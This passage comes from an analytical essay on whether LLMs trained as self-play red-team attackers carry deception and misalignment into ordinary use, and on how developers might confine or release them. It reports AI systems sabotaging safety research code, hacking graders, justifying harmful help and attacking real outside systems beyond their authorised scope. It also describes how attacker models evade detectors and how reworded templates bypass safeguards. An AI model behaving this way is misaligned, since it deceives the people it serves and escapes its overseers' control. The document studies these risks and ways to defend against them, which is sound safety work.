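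Betley and colleagues also ran a control that bears directly on attacker models. They kept the flawed code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. In the original examples, it evidently came from the assistant betraying the person it was supposed to help, rather than from writing flawed code alone.

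An attacker's situation is closer to that of the control. Self-RedTeam's instructions introduce the model as a helpful red-teaming assistant that developers use, so it writes attacks because someone with a legitimate purpose has asked for them. But nobody was deceived in the educational examples, while an attacker is open with the developer but deceives the defender. The control also used fixed example answers, whereas reinforcement learning can reward tactics that no one asked for.

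In another variation, the training examples contained flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model became broadly misaligned, but only when the trigger was present. An attacker's instructions could act as a similar trigger, so that whatever the model learns under them appears only when they are in the prompt. That would protect ordinary users, but tests that left out the trigger would miss a harmful tendency. The loosely matching triggers in *Conditional misalignment*, described earlier, show that this protection can fail.

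The effect can occur without training on code and in small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, produced it by training models on bad advice in several fields, such as car maintenance, while good advice in the same fields did not produce it. Betley and colleagues had found it less evident in smaller models, but according to Kaczér and colleagues, later work induced it consistently in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 adapters in only a few layers. The 3- to 14-billion-parameter models in most self-play research are therefore large enough to show it. Training only an adapter also doesn't keep a tendency narrow while the adapter is active, even if removing the adapter would remove the tendency.

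The OpenAI study also found broad misalignment in helpful-only models, which some attackers start from. Forgetting refusals can't explain the misalignment in these models, because they never learned to refuse. This complicates a possible explanation that Kaczér and colleagues mention, that narrow training makes a model forget its safety training.

The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. They found a small number of features that controlled the misalignment. Strengthening them in the original model made it misbehave, and weakening them in the fine-tuned model reduced the misbehaviour. The most influential feature was associated with toxic characters. Playing an impostor thousands of times might strengthen the same features in ordinary conversation, which would be an early sign that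 attack training affects behaviour outside the role. This is plausible, but no one has yet measured it in attackers.

The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replaced the original eight test questions with 240 prompts in eight categories and tested models at successive points in training. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early could teach the skill without causing the misalignment. It is harder to decide when to stop in self-play, because the attacker's task keeps getting harder as the defender improves, and a developer who wants a strong attacker has a reason to continue.

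### When the bad behaviour earns a reward

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas most attackers are trained with reinforcement learning and find the rewarded behaviour themselves. In the OpenAI study, using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers in narrow fields also made it broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a helpful-only model than in one trained to refuse.

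Anthropic's work on reward hacking is closer still to a real training run. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

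This parallels attacker models that exploit their graders, such as those at OpenAI that learned to trigger false failures. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which even harmless reward hacks led to broad misalignment.

The parallel is weaker for the rest of an attacker's job. A coding model that cheats is violating its instructions, while an attacker that impersonates an administrator is following them. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but the misalignment didn't spread. By that logic, the attacker's authorised deceptions are less worrying than its unauthorised tricks, although the deceptions look much worse in a transcript.

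Training on harmless material can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code became more willing to help with harmful requests. The models sometimes reasoned their way into helping by inventing an innocent user or setting that would justify the request.

This behaviour is almost exactly what one would look for in a former attacker, but it appeared after maths training. Researchers who tested an attacker without a comparison group might therefore attribute it to the attack training. Yong and Bach also found that including a small amount of safety reasoning data in training was enough to prevent the problem. If the attacker and defender share weights, the defender's training could have the same effect.

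### The argument for carry-over

The case for expecting carry-over rests on several claims, each of which could fail.

Attackers practise impersonation and concealment, which would be wrong elsewhere, but the role is authorised. The developer knows about the deception, wants it, and uses the results to protect people. On this view, an attacker resembles an actor playing a thief. Betley and colleagues' educational control supports this, since models trained to write insecure code for a stated educational purpose did not become broadly misaligned.

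The objection is incomplete, though. Training still rewards obedience and hostility equally, and it also rewards some behaviour the developer never authorised, such as tricking the grader.

The argument next assumes that the model learns something general about misleading others. The objection is that the target is another model, so fooling it in a test hurts nobody, and a tendency to fool test programs might never extend to people.

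This is a fair point about Self-RedTeam, where the exchange ends after one reply. In GPT-Red's simulated scenarios, however, the defender has a user, and a successful attack typically leaks that user's data or spends their money. The attacks also work by imitating messages from real people and organisations. Even a tendency to deceive only models would do plenty of harm, now that AI agents deal with one another on behalf of their users.

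The argument also needs training to spread the tendency beyond the attacker's prompts, although nothing in an attacker-only run rewards that. Let u be an ordinary request and z a misleading answer to it. One training step along the attacker's gradient g_A, with learning rate η, changes the log-probability of z by approximately

η · ⟨∇ log π(z | u), g_A⟩

The attacker's reward doesn't depend on how the model answers u, so any change in that answer is a side effect of using the same weights for both kinds of prompt. The inner product could be positive, negative or close to zero.

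The effects of even a small overlap could add up over many steps. If each step raised the log-probability of z by 0.005, then 400 steps would raise it by 2 and multiply the probability by about 7.4. A model that gave a misleading answer once in 1,000 tries would then give it about once in 135. If the overlap changed sign from step to step, the effects could cancel out.

There is some reason to expect a positive overlap. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable once learned. Training would therefore tend towards general misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* makes a similar prediction about another kind of trained misreporting: a model taught to deny having preferences may become less truthful about itself in general. That prediction is also an inference from the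 work on emergent misalignment, not a separate measurement.

However, the attacker's instructions are long, unusual and present in every attack, so the model can easily use them as a cue for when to attack, like the trigger in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Sharing weights strengthens this cue, because the same model is rewarded for safe and helpful replies whenever the instructions are missing. An attacker with its own weights lacks that contrast and may never see an ordinary conversation during training, unless the developer mixes some in, as OpenAI did. Separate weights keep the released model safest, but they may also produce the attacker whose habits are least confined to its role.

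Lastly, the tendency has to survive later training. In the OpenAI study, fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Any released model receives far more training than that. But when MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training with chat-like prompts, their model behaved well in chats and remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Attackers such as GPT-Red learned in agent-like settings, so good behaviour in chat would be weak evidence that the tendency had gone.

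The claim that the behaviour spreads beyond the attacker's prompts seems the least certain of these. The evidence from code and bad advice shows that this can happen, and the controls show that a legitimate purpose or a clear trigger can stop or confine it. Attackers usually have both, so strong, general hostility is unlikely in a model trained the way Self-RedTeam's was. Such a model might still deceive more readily when a prompt resembles an attack task, or when another model is an obstacle to its goal.

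### Claude models that attacked real systems

An authorised role protects outsiders only if the model detects when the authorisation stops applying. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into an outside organisation's real systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a fourth case. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

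These models were not trained through attacker-defender self-play, and they were instructed to attack throughout, so the incidents are not evidence of a disposition that appears in ordinary use. They are still a reason not to rely on the objections about authorisation and harmless targets. The models had been told that their targets were simulated, and they kept acting as if this were true after the evidence suggested otherwise. An attacker trained on thousands of simulated victims might make the same mistake with a real one, without having become hostile.

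Such cases also seem to be rare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have obtained internet access, missed the fourth case, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Neither number can be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because the model may have had no opportunity to misbehave in most of those transcripts. METR, an independent evaluation group, has signed an agreement to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

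### An experiment that would decide the matter

A fairly small experiment could separate the explanations. Four groups would start from the same chat model, with its safety training intact. Padmakumar and colleagues' success with Qwen3 8B shows that such a model can learn to attack. Each group would train for the same number of steps with the same drift penalty.

| Group | Training | What it would show |
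|---|---|---|
| Attacker-only | Writes attacks and never defends | The effect of attack practice with nothing to offset it |
| Shared weights | Plays both roles | Whether practice at defending removes or hides that effect |
| Adapters | Plays both roles, with an adapter for each | Whether the effect sits in the attacker's adapter |
| Harmless rewriting | Rewrites unclear requests so that another model answers them correctly | The effect of reinforcement learning on rewriting in general |

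The harmless-rewriting group is included because of results like Yong and Bach's. Like the attacker, the model in this group receives a request, rewrites it, and earns a reward that depends on another model's reply. The only difference is that its task involves no deception. If this group changed as much as the attackers, deception would not be the cause.

For the adapter group, the testers would examine the model with the attacker's adapter on but without the attacker's instructions, and again with the defender's adapter on. With neither adapter on, it is the original model. La Malfa and colleagues compared role gradients for shared weights and for separate adapters on the same conversations. The same method could estimate the inner product above, using misleading answers to ordinary requests in place of the defender's replies, and might reveal carry-over before it appeared in behaviour.

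Splitting the attacker-only group by its instructions would also be useful. In half the runs, the model would be told that developers had authorised the attacks for safety testing, and in the other half it would be given only the goal. This would repeat Betley and colleagues' educational control under reinforcement learning, with real attacks. If behaviour outside the role changed only in the runs without authorisation, a developer could prevent the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the attacks are authorised.

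All the groups would then do ordinary tasks in which a lie would help. A model might have to report on a search it couldn't run because the tool was broken, as in one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, or negotiate a refund. Half of the negotiations would be with a person, or a convincing simulation of one, and half with another company's agent, to test whether models that deceive other models also deceive people. The 240 prompts from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* would test for cruder hostility. The graders should not know which group an answer came from, and the judge used in training should not be one of the graders.

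The testers would run each test without special instructions, with cues that closely resembled the attacker's instructions, and with cues that loosely resembled them. They would repeat the tests at several points during training, since misalignment can appear late, and again after training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

Detecting small effects would take a lot of data. Distinguishing a 1% rate of misleading answers from a 3% rate takes about 770 independent answers per group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One trained model per group would not be enough, however many answers it gave, because training runs vary. For example, one of Liu and colleagues' two Llama checkpoints refused to write attacks, while the other complied.

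Five runs per group would make twenty runs. Liu and colleagues' basic self-play run on Llama 3.1 8B took 2 hours and 43 minutes, so twenty would take about 54 hours on the same hardware. Splitting the attackers by instruction would add a few more runs, and the testing would probably take longer than the training.

The clearest evidence that attack training changes behaviour outside the role would be an attacker-only group that misled people more often than both the original model and the harmless-rewriting group, on prompts with no trace of the attacker's instructions. If the difference appeared only on prompts that resembled those instructions, the behaviour would be mostly confined to the role, but similar prompts could still trigger it. If the difference appeared in the attacker-only group but not in models that used shared weights to attack and defend, practice at defending would have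 suppressed it, and tests on prompts resembling the attacker's instructions would help show how thoroughly it had done so.

A negative result would be less conclusive. Developers would learn a good deal about 8-billion-parameter models trained for a few hours, but only the comparison of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 suggested earlier would answer the question for an attacker of GPT-Red's size.

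## Training methods that may keep attack behaviour inside the role

Developers can try to prevent attack behaviour from carrying over into other contexts without knowing how strong the effect is. They can ask for the unwanted behaviour explicitly in the training prompts, keep the attacker close to the model it started from, mix ordinary tasks into its training, or build limits into its reward. Giving the attacker its own adapter keeps what it learns out of the defender, but attack habits could still spread to the attacker's other behaviour. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models fine-tuned on bad advice or flawed code, so we have to infer how well they would work on attackers.

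### Requesting the behaviour in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits a behaviour they don't want the model to keep. They leave the instruction out when using the trained model. Two groups published the method in October 2025, both in papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who did not write *TriPlay-RL*, mostly studied emergent misalignment. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied cheating on code, flattery, toxic replies and reliance on misleading patterns in data.

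In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picked up both habits. When each training prompt told it to speak Spanish, it later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. In supervised fine-tuning, the push towards each word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. For a Spanish word with a probability of 1%, this factor is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the factor falls to 0.05.

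The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant removed most of the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour from their training data, even without the instruction. An attacker trained this way might not become hostile in general but still disguise requests when nobody had asked it to, which a developer would also want to prevent.

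One of Wichers and colleagues' experiments is closer to an attacker's work, since an attacker also needs to persuade its target but has no need to be hostile. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 24,000 replies from a debate forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training instructions that asked for a nasty reply made the model less abusive than a safety instruction added only at test time did. The replies also scored slightly higher for persuasiveness, though the judge model may simply have given politer replies higher scores.

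### Why it might work for attackers

A prompted attacker already has something like an inoculation prompt, because its standing instructions request the attack. But the argument about surprising words doesn't apply directly, because attackers learn by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes its own training text, and the updates depend on which attempts score above average.

Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts and four succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If all eight attempts are deceptive, their advantages add up to zero, so training doesn't favour deception as such. If four are deceptive, and three of those succeed but only one honest attempt does, the deceptive attempts add up to +2 and the honest ones to −2, so training makes the model more deceptive.

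An instruction that gets the model to deceive from the start would leave less deception for training to add, though training would still reward more convincing deception. The best support for inoculation under reinforcement learning is Anthropic's reward-hacking study, in which giving the model permission to cheat stopped the misalignment from spreading.

The same reasoning suggests choosing an instruction that draws out the behaviour strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues found that such instructions usually worked better. The correlation between how strongly an instruction drew out the behaviour and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, the untuned Qwen2 model didn't respond to any of the instructions, so a developer couldn't have used this test to choose between them.

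An attacker's usual instructions don't cover all the behaviour that training rewards. Developers normally tell the attacker to write attacks without also permitting it to trick the grader, and Self-RedTeam's instructions for harmless seeds omit the fact that a refusal by the defender earns a reward. A developer could add both the permission and the missing fact, but the permission may encourage more tricks and make the attacker less useful.

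### Where inoculation fails

The instruction has to describe the behaviour fairly accurately. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction mentioning subtle errors in the model's code prevented broad misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed to. In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. Telling the model that it was evil did much less to prevent this than telling it that it was evil only when it saw an unusual marker.

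Small changes in wording can also matter for no obvious reason. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples that taught it to flatter users, telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced the flattery much more than telling it to "respond" as if the solution was correct.

A greater worry for attackers is that similar prompts can bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts still drew broad misalignment from inoculated models. One was just a statement that the model wrote insecure code, which had not appeared in the training prompts and included no general instruction to be malicious. They saw a similar pattern in models trained on insecure code for educational purposes, so those models are less reassuring than they seemed. The stated purpose had kept the misalignment out of ordinary conversations, but some prompts could still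 elicit it.

Someone who does security work might easily write a prompt that resembles an attacker's instructions. If inoculation ties broad hostility to those instructions, it would protect most users but leave people who ask for help with security testing more exposed to that hostility.

Later tests found smaller effects than Tan and colleagues' original results. Kaczér and colleagues used the same kind of evil-assistant instruction while training Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The instruction reduced broad misalignment by an average of 42% across the four datasets in the 7-billion-parameter model and 80% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may follow the instruction more fully during training, which would fit Wichers and colleagues' finding about instructions that draw out the behaviour.

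### How the in-training defences compare

Kaczér and colleagues ran the same tests on other defences. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In the table, the broad misalignment columns show the average reduction compared with training without a defence. The narrow behaviour columns show the average amount that remained, as a percentage of the amount without a defence. Each score behind these averages comes from a single training run.

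| Defence | Broad misalignment, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B | Narrow behaviour, 7B | Narrow behaviour, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | −42% | −80% | 93% | 66% |
| Drift penalty | −92% | −93% | 49% | 37% |
| Persona-vector steering | −97% | −98% | 53% | 24% |
| Ordinary data, random choice | −87% | −82% | 99% | 91% |
| Ordinary data, selected | −94% | −87% | 102% | 91% |

The columns for narrow behaviour matter because the attacker still has to learn to attack, so a defence that prevents carry-over by stopping all learning would be useless here.

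Persona-vector steering adds a pattern of internal activity associated with an evil character during training, so that the weights don't need to produce it. It gave the best protection against broad misalignment, but it also interfered with learning in a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without steering, stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. The method therefore looks like a poor choice for most attackers, which also learn by reinforcement learning.

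An inoculation prompt did not interfere with learning in the same test, where the model reached 91%. However, the test measured only success at mathematics, not whether inoculation prevents misalignment under reinforcement learning.

### The drift penalty and its cost

Kaczér and colleagues applied the drift penalty only to the fine-tuning data, but the protection extended to unrelated questions. The protection depends on the strength of the penalty, λ, as the results for bad medical advice on the 7B model show.

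| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

A mild penalty halved the broad misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour. A penalty strong enough to remove nearly all of the broad misalignment also reduced the narrow behaviour by about a third, and the strongest penalty shown stopped the model from learning most of the narrow behaviour.

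The penalty can also stop the model from learning harmless tasks that are far from what it already does. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three altered versions, but with λ at 0.1 it never scored above 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. Writing attacks might be like either task, depending on whether the starting model already writes them when asked.

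Self-RedTeam's coefficient of 0.01 and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play's 0.3 can't be compared with the coefficients in the table. Both methods use reinforcement learning, which weighs the penalty against rewards, while the table's results come from fine-tuning, which weighs it against a prediction loss. The mathematics test did use reinforcement learning, and accuracy was 88% with a coefficient of 0.1, 78% with 0.3 and 61%, below the accuracy before training, with 1.0.

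The protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment spreads after even a little further training without the penalty. A developer who used the penalty while training an attacker but dropped it for a final round might lose most of the benefit.

For attackers, it might be better to penalise drift only on ordinary conversations. This would directly discourage attack behaviour from carrying over into those conversations, while letting the model's attacks change as much as necessary. It would require extra computation, since attack training doesn't otherwise use ordinary conversations.

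### Mixing in ordinary data

Mixing ordinary examples into training also trains the model to behave normally. If an update makes the model hostile in general, its answers to the ordinary examples get worse, and the next updates correct this. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% harmless question-and-answer pairs to the fine-tuning data, which removed most of the broad misalignment and almost none of the narrow behaviour being trained.

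The choice of examples matters. Kaczér and colleagues gave each one the score

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where L_mis is the average loss on the answer under several deliberately misaligned models, L_al is the loss under the original model, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A higher loss means that the model finds the answer less likely. If an answer has a loss of 1.8 under the misaligned models and 1.2 under the original, its score is about 0.5. An answer with losses of 1.25 and 1.2 scores about 0.04. The first example is more useful, because a model drifting towards misalignment would find it harder to reproduce.

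Kaczér and colleagues filtered out refusals, which made up many of the highest-scoring answers, because including them led to more incoherent answers to general questions. They also never selected examples using misaligned models trained on the dataset they were testing, so the selected examples worked against kinds of bad data that had played no part in the selection.

The method needs little extra compute. Training takes about 5% longer, and scoring 10,000 candidate examples takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. Selected examples also led to fewer incoherent answers than randomly chosen ones. After training on bad security advice, 19% of the 7B model's answers to general questions were incoherent without a defence, 26% with random examples and 15% with selected ones.

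A developer could compute the score for an attacker by using an early version of that attacker in place of the misaligned models. If the attacker and its starting model had nearly the same loss on every ordinary example, that would also be some evidence against carry-over.

Some self-play schemes already mix in ordinary data, for other reasons. Kaczér and colleagues tested a close equivalent of Self-RedTeam's example answers, which they produced by having the original model answer randomly chosen prompts. When these answers made up 5% of the data, they reduced broad misalignment in the 7B model by an average of 88%. Self-RedTeam uses a far larger share, so it may well have some protection against carry-over.

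Wallace and colleagues added ordinary tasks covering instruction following and honesty to GPT-Red's training. These could be more useful than general chat examples, because dishonesty is probably the behaviour an attacker is most likely to carry over into ordinary tasks. But neither they nor the Self-RedTeam paper reported testing whether the added data reduces carry-over. That would require training the same attacker with and without the data and comparing the two on ordinary tasks.

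### Limits written into the reward

A developer can also refuse to reward attacks that break the rules of the exercise, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The rules limited what GPT-Red could change, and some scenarios also set a maximum length or required the attack to match the format of the tool's normal output. Wallace and colleagues introduced these checks to keep attacks realistic, but they could also limit how much attack behaviour carries over outside the role. An attacker that isn't rewarded for breaking the rules is less likely to learn to put winning above them.

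The protection depends on the size of the penalty and the quality of the checks. Let p be the chance that a permitted attack succeeds, q the chance that a forbidden one would succeed if nobody checked it, and c the chance that the checks catch it. If success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, forbidden attacks pay better whenever

q · (1 − c) > p

Suppose forbidden attacks would work 90% of the time if not caught, and the checks catch 95% of them. The average reward for trying one is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Early in training, when permitted attacks succeed 10% of the time, the attacker does better by following the rules. Once the defender has improved and only 2% of permitted attacks succeed, the average reward for breaking the rules is more than twice that for following them.

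Self-play is designed to make permitted attacks harder, so a limit that worked at the start could fail later. Subtracting 1 point for each forbidden attack that the checks catch would lower the attacker's average reward to 0.045 − 0.95, or about −0.9. But the checks will sometimes reject a legitimate new kind of attack, so the penalty may teach the attacker to avoid anything unusual.

Wallace and colleagues judged their checks highly effective after inspecting them qualitatively. But even perfect checks would restrict only where GPT-Red attacks. GPT-Red still earns the full reward for deceiving the defender within those limits, so the method does little about a general habit of deception.

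### GPT-6 Cyber and authorised scope

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, 2026, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable software flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The model attacks software, and OpenAI did not present it as a self-play attacker, but the training problem is similar because the model has to attack effectively without attacking everything it can reach.

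The system card's main scope test gives the model a hard assignment in an environment where the supporting services are easy to break into but off limits. As in the calculation above, the permitted route seldom works and the forbidden one usually does. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that the test draws on a July incident in which agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task.

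GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When the testers added the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations. That result doesn't rule out a low but nonzero rate. For example, a model with no violations in 1,000 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

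GPT-6 Cyber evidently didn't have to be a weak attacker to stay in scope. Riley reports that an early research campaign with the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. OpenAI says the model beats GPT-6 Astra, on which it is based, at most hacking tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

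The scope training may not account for much of the improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra already had a 0% rate in OpenAI's test of attacks on off-limits services, and GPT-6 Cyber could have inherited this behaviour from it. A fairer test would compare two versions of GPT-6 Cyber trained on the same hacking tasks, one with the scope training and one without.

Results also depend on how clearly the instructions set limits. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts OpenAI's report that Astra never exceeded its authorised target with less favourable findings from outside testers. In the UK AI Security Institute exercise described earlier, Astra targeted outside projects much less often when its instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

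Stating the limits in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will stay within them either. OpenAI describes another of the institute's exercises, in which the prompt specified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted outside the test range and accounted for two of the 19 events the institute identified.

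### Evidence for each method

| Method | Evidence | Tested for carry-over on a self-play attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced broad misalignment by 42% to 80% in Kaczér and colleagues' tests, but similar prompts can bring it back | Not in the studies described here |
| Drift penalty | Reduced broad misalignment by 92% to 93%, but also about half or more of the narrow behaviour | Self-RedTeam and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play use one, with no such test reported |
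| Ordinary data | Reduced broad misalignment by 82% to 94% and kept most of the narrow behaviour | Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red use it, with no such test reported |
| No reward for forbidden attacks | A reasoned argument, with no measured effect on carry-over | GPT-Red uses it, with no such test reported |
| Training to stay in scope | GPT-6 Cyber broke scope in 0.07% of runs, though Astra may already have had this restraint | No, GPT-6 Cyber's test covers hacking tasks |

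## How developers confine, release or discard attackers

Once training ends, a developer has to decide what to do with a model that has learned to attack other models. The options depend on which weights hold that skill. A developer can restrict access to a separate attacker model or delete it, and can detach an attacker's adapter. If the attacker and defender share the same weights, releasing the defender also releases the attacker.

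### GPT-Red's confinement

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and will not release it. OpenAI explained in its announcement that it keeps GPT-Red separate from deployed models so that adversaries can't get hold of its malicious capabilities. The deployed models still gain robustness from its attacks.

This reason concerns what other people might do with GPT-Red, not any hostile tendency in the model itself. Restricting access protects against misuse by outsiders. But if GPT-Red had become inclined to deceive outside its role, the OpenAI employees who work with it would be most exposed, and they would need other protections, such as limits on its tools and independent checks of its results. An attacker that held back its best attacks would also make OpenAI's models look more robust than they are. Wallace and colleagues report no such behavior, and human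 red-teamers provide a partial check on it.

OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks outside the confinement, as prompts for training its production models and as tests of those models. GPT-Red also attacked the live vending machine agent, and OpenAI disclosed the flaws it found. The paper by Wallace and colleagues prints examples of working attacks and describes the training method in some detail, so OpenAI is withholding the model much more strictly than the idea behind it. Choquette-Choo, one of the lead researchers, doesn't think the idea is enough to build such an attacker. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes him as saying that training one is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

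In the announcement and the main text of the paper, OpenAI doesn't say how it stores GPT-Red, which employees can run it, or when it would delete the model. It also doesn't say what happened to GPT-Red's precursors, the progressively stronger attackers that OpenAI trained over the preceding six months. "Internal use only" could therefore mean anything from a handful of authorised users to a tool available across the company. One stated aim was an attacker that employees could deploy in many different ways, which suggests fairly wide use.

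### Detaching an adapter

If the attacker is trained as a separate adapter, the developer can remove it more cleanly by releasing the base model with only the defender's adapter. The released weights never contained the attacker's learned behavior, so the developer doesn't have to rely on later training to erase it. The defender's adapter may still have changed through exposure to attacks.

The attacker's adapter is also small enough to copy easily. The largest adapters that La Malfa and colleagues trained for their 14-billion-parameter model added 250 million parameters across both roles. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 0.5 gigabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the base model. If the base model is public, anyone who obtains the attacker's adapter can attach it to recreate the full attacker. Detaching the adapter protects users of the released model, but the developer still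 has to secure or delete the adapter file.

Some developers publish role-specific adapters. *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes them for Llama 3.1 8B, presumably with the attacker's among them.

### When the attacker ships with the defender

Self-RedTeam trains every weight in the model for both roles, so there is no separate attacker component to remove. Anyone who has the defender can try to make it act as the attacker by giving it the attacker's instructions. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models need extra safeguards against misuse, particularly in the attacker role, and they suggest three such safeguards.

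One is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the user's message. It would describe the main features of the attacker's instruction templates and tell the model to refuse requests that match them. This takes very little work and no retraining, but Liu and colleagues admit that it "cannot guarantee comprehensive protection" against sophisticated jailbreaks or prompt injections. A user could also reword the template so that it no longer matches the system prompt's description. The reworded template might still bring out the attacker, since research on emergent misalignment has found that triggers can work even when they match only loosely.

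For stronger protection, Liu and colleagues recommend running a safety classifier, such as LlamaGuard, alongside the model. The classifier checks each request, monitors the reply as the model generates it, and stops the reply if it detects an attack. Self-RedTeam's reward may make attacks easier to detect, because an attacker given a harmful seed receives a bonus only if WildGuard still labels the rewritten prompt harmful. Training doesn't reward the attacker for hiding harm from WildGuard, so a similar classifier should recognise many of its attacks.

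Attackers trained with other rewards may be harder to catch. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that its attacker, RL-Hammer, can evade several prompt injection detectors. Unlike LlamaGuard, these detectors flag text meant to hijack a model, but the result shows that a classifier's usefulness depends on what the attacker learned to evade.

Both safeguards work only while the developer, or someone the developer trusts, runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can write a different system prompt and leave out the classifier. The remaining safeguard is to restrict the download. Liu and colleagues promised to require users to acknowledge the risks and commit to legitimate uses before downloading their checkpoints.

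Developers have restricted access to at least one checkpoint. In February 2026, the *Model Card for Self-RedTeam-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* required visitors to log in, share their contact information and accept conditions before downloading the files. The notice didn't mention anyone reviewing requests. Developers can use this kind of gate to see who has downloaded the model and to discourage casual misuse, but it relies on users keeping their word.

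The same card also gives sample code for using the model as an attacker and points to four instruction templates stored with the model, covering harmful and harmless seeds, with and without written reasoning. A disclaimer restricts this mode to research. The sample output shows Qwen's ordinary system prompt, without the suggested instruction to refuse attack templates, and the sample code doesn't run a classifier. Someone who passes the gate and follows the card therefore gets a working attacker without either safeguard.

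This is a reasonable choice for researchers who want others to study the attacker. But once the model is downloaded, the only safeguard is the user's agreement to the conditions.

### Publishing attackers and their code

Restricting access to an attacker's weights does little if people can train the attacker themselves. The *Self-RedTeam* code page provides the training code and data without such a restriction. It describes using four GPUs for training and four more for the judge. Liu and colleagues' full run on Llama 3.1 8B took just over three and a half hours, or about 28 GPU-hours on that hardware. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $57.

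At least one outside developer has already trained a model from Self-RedTeam's public code. The model is in the SafeSelfPlay collection, where it is described as a reproduction, not one of the original checkpoints. It can help check Liu and colleagues' results, but it also gives people another shared-weight attacker, and the original researchers don't control its distribution.

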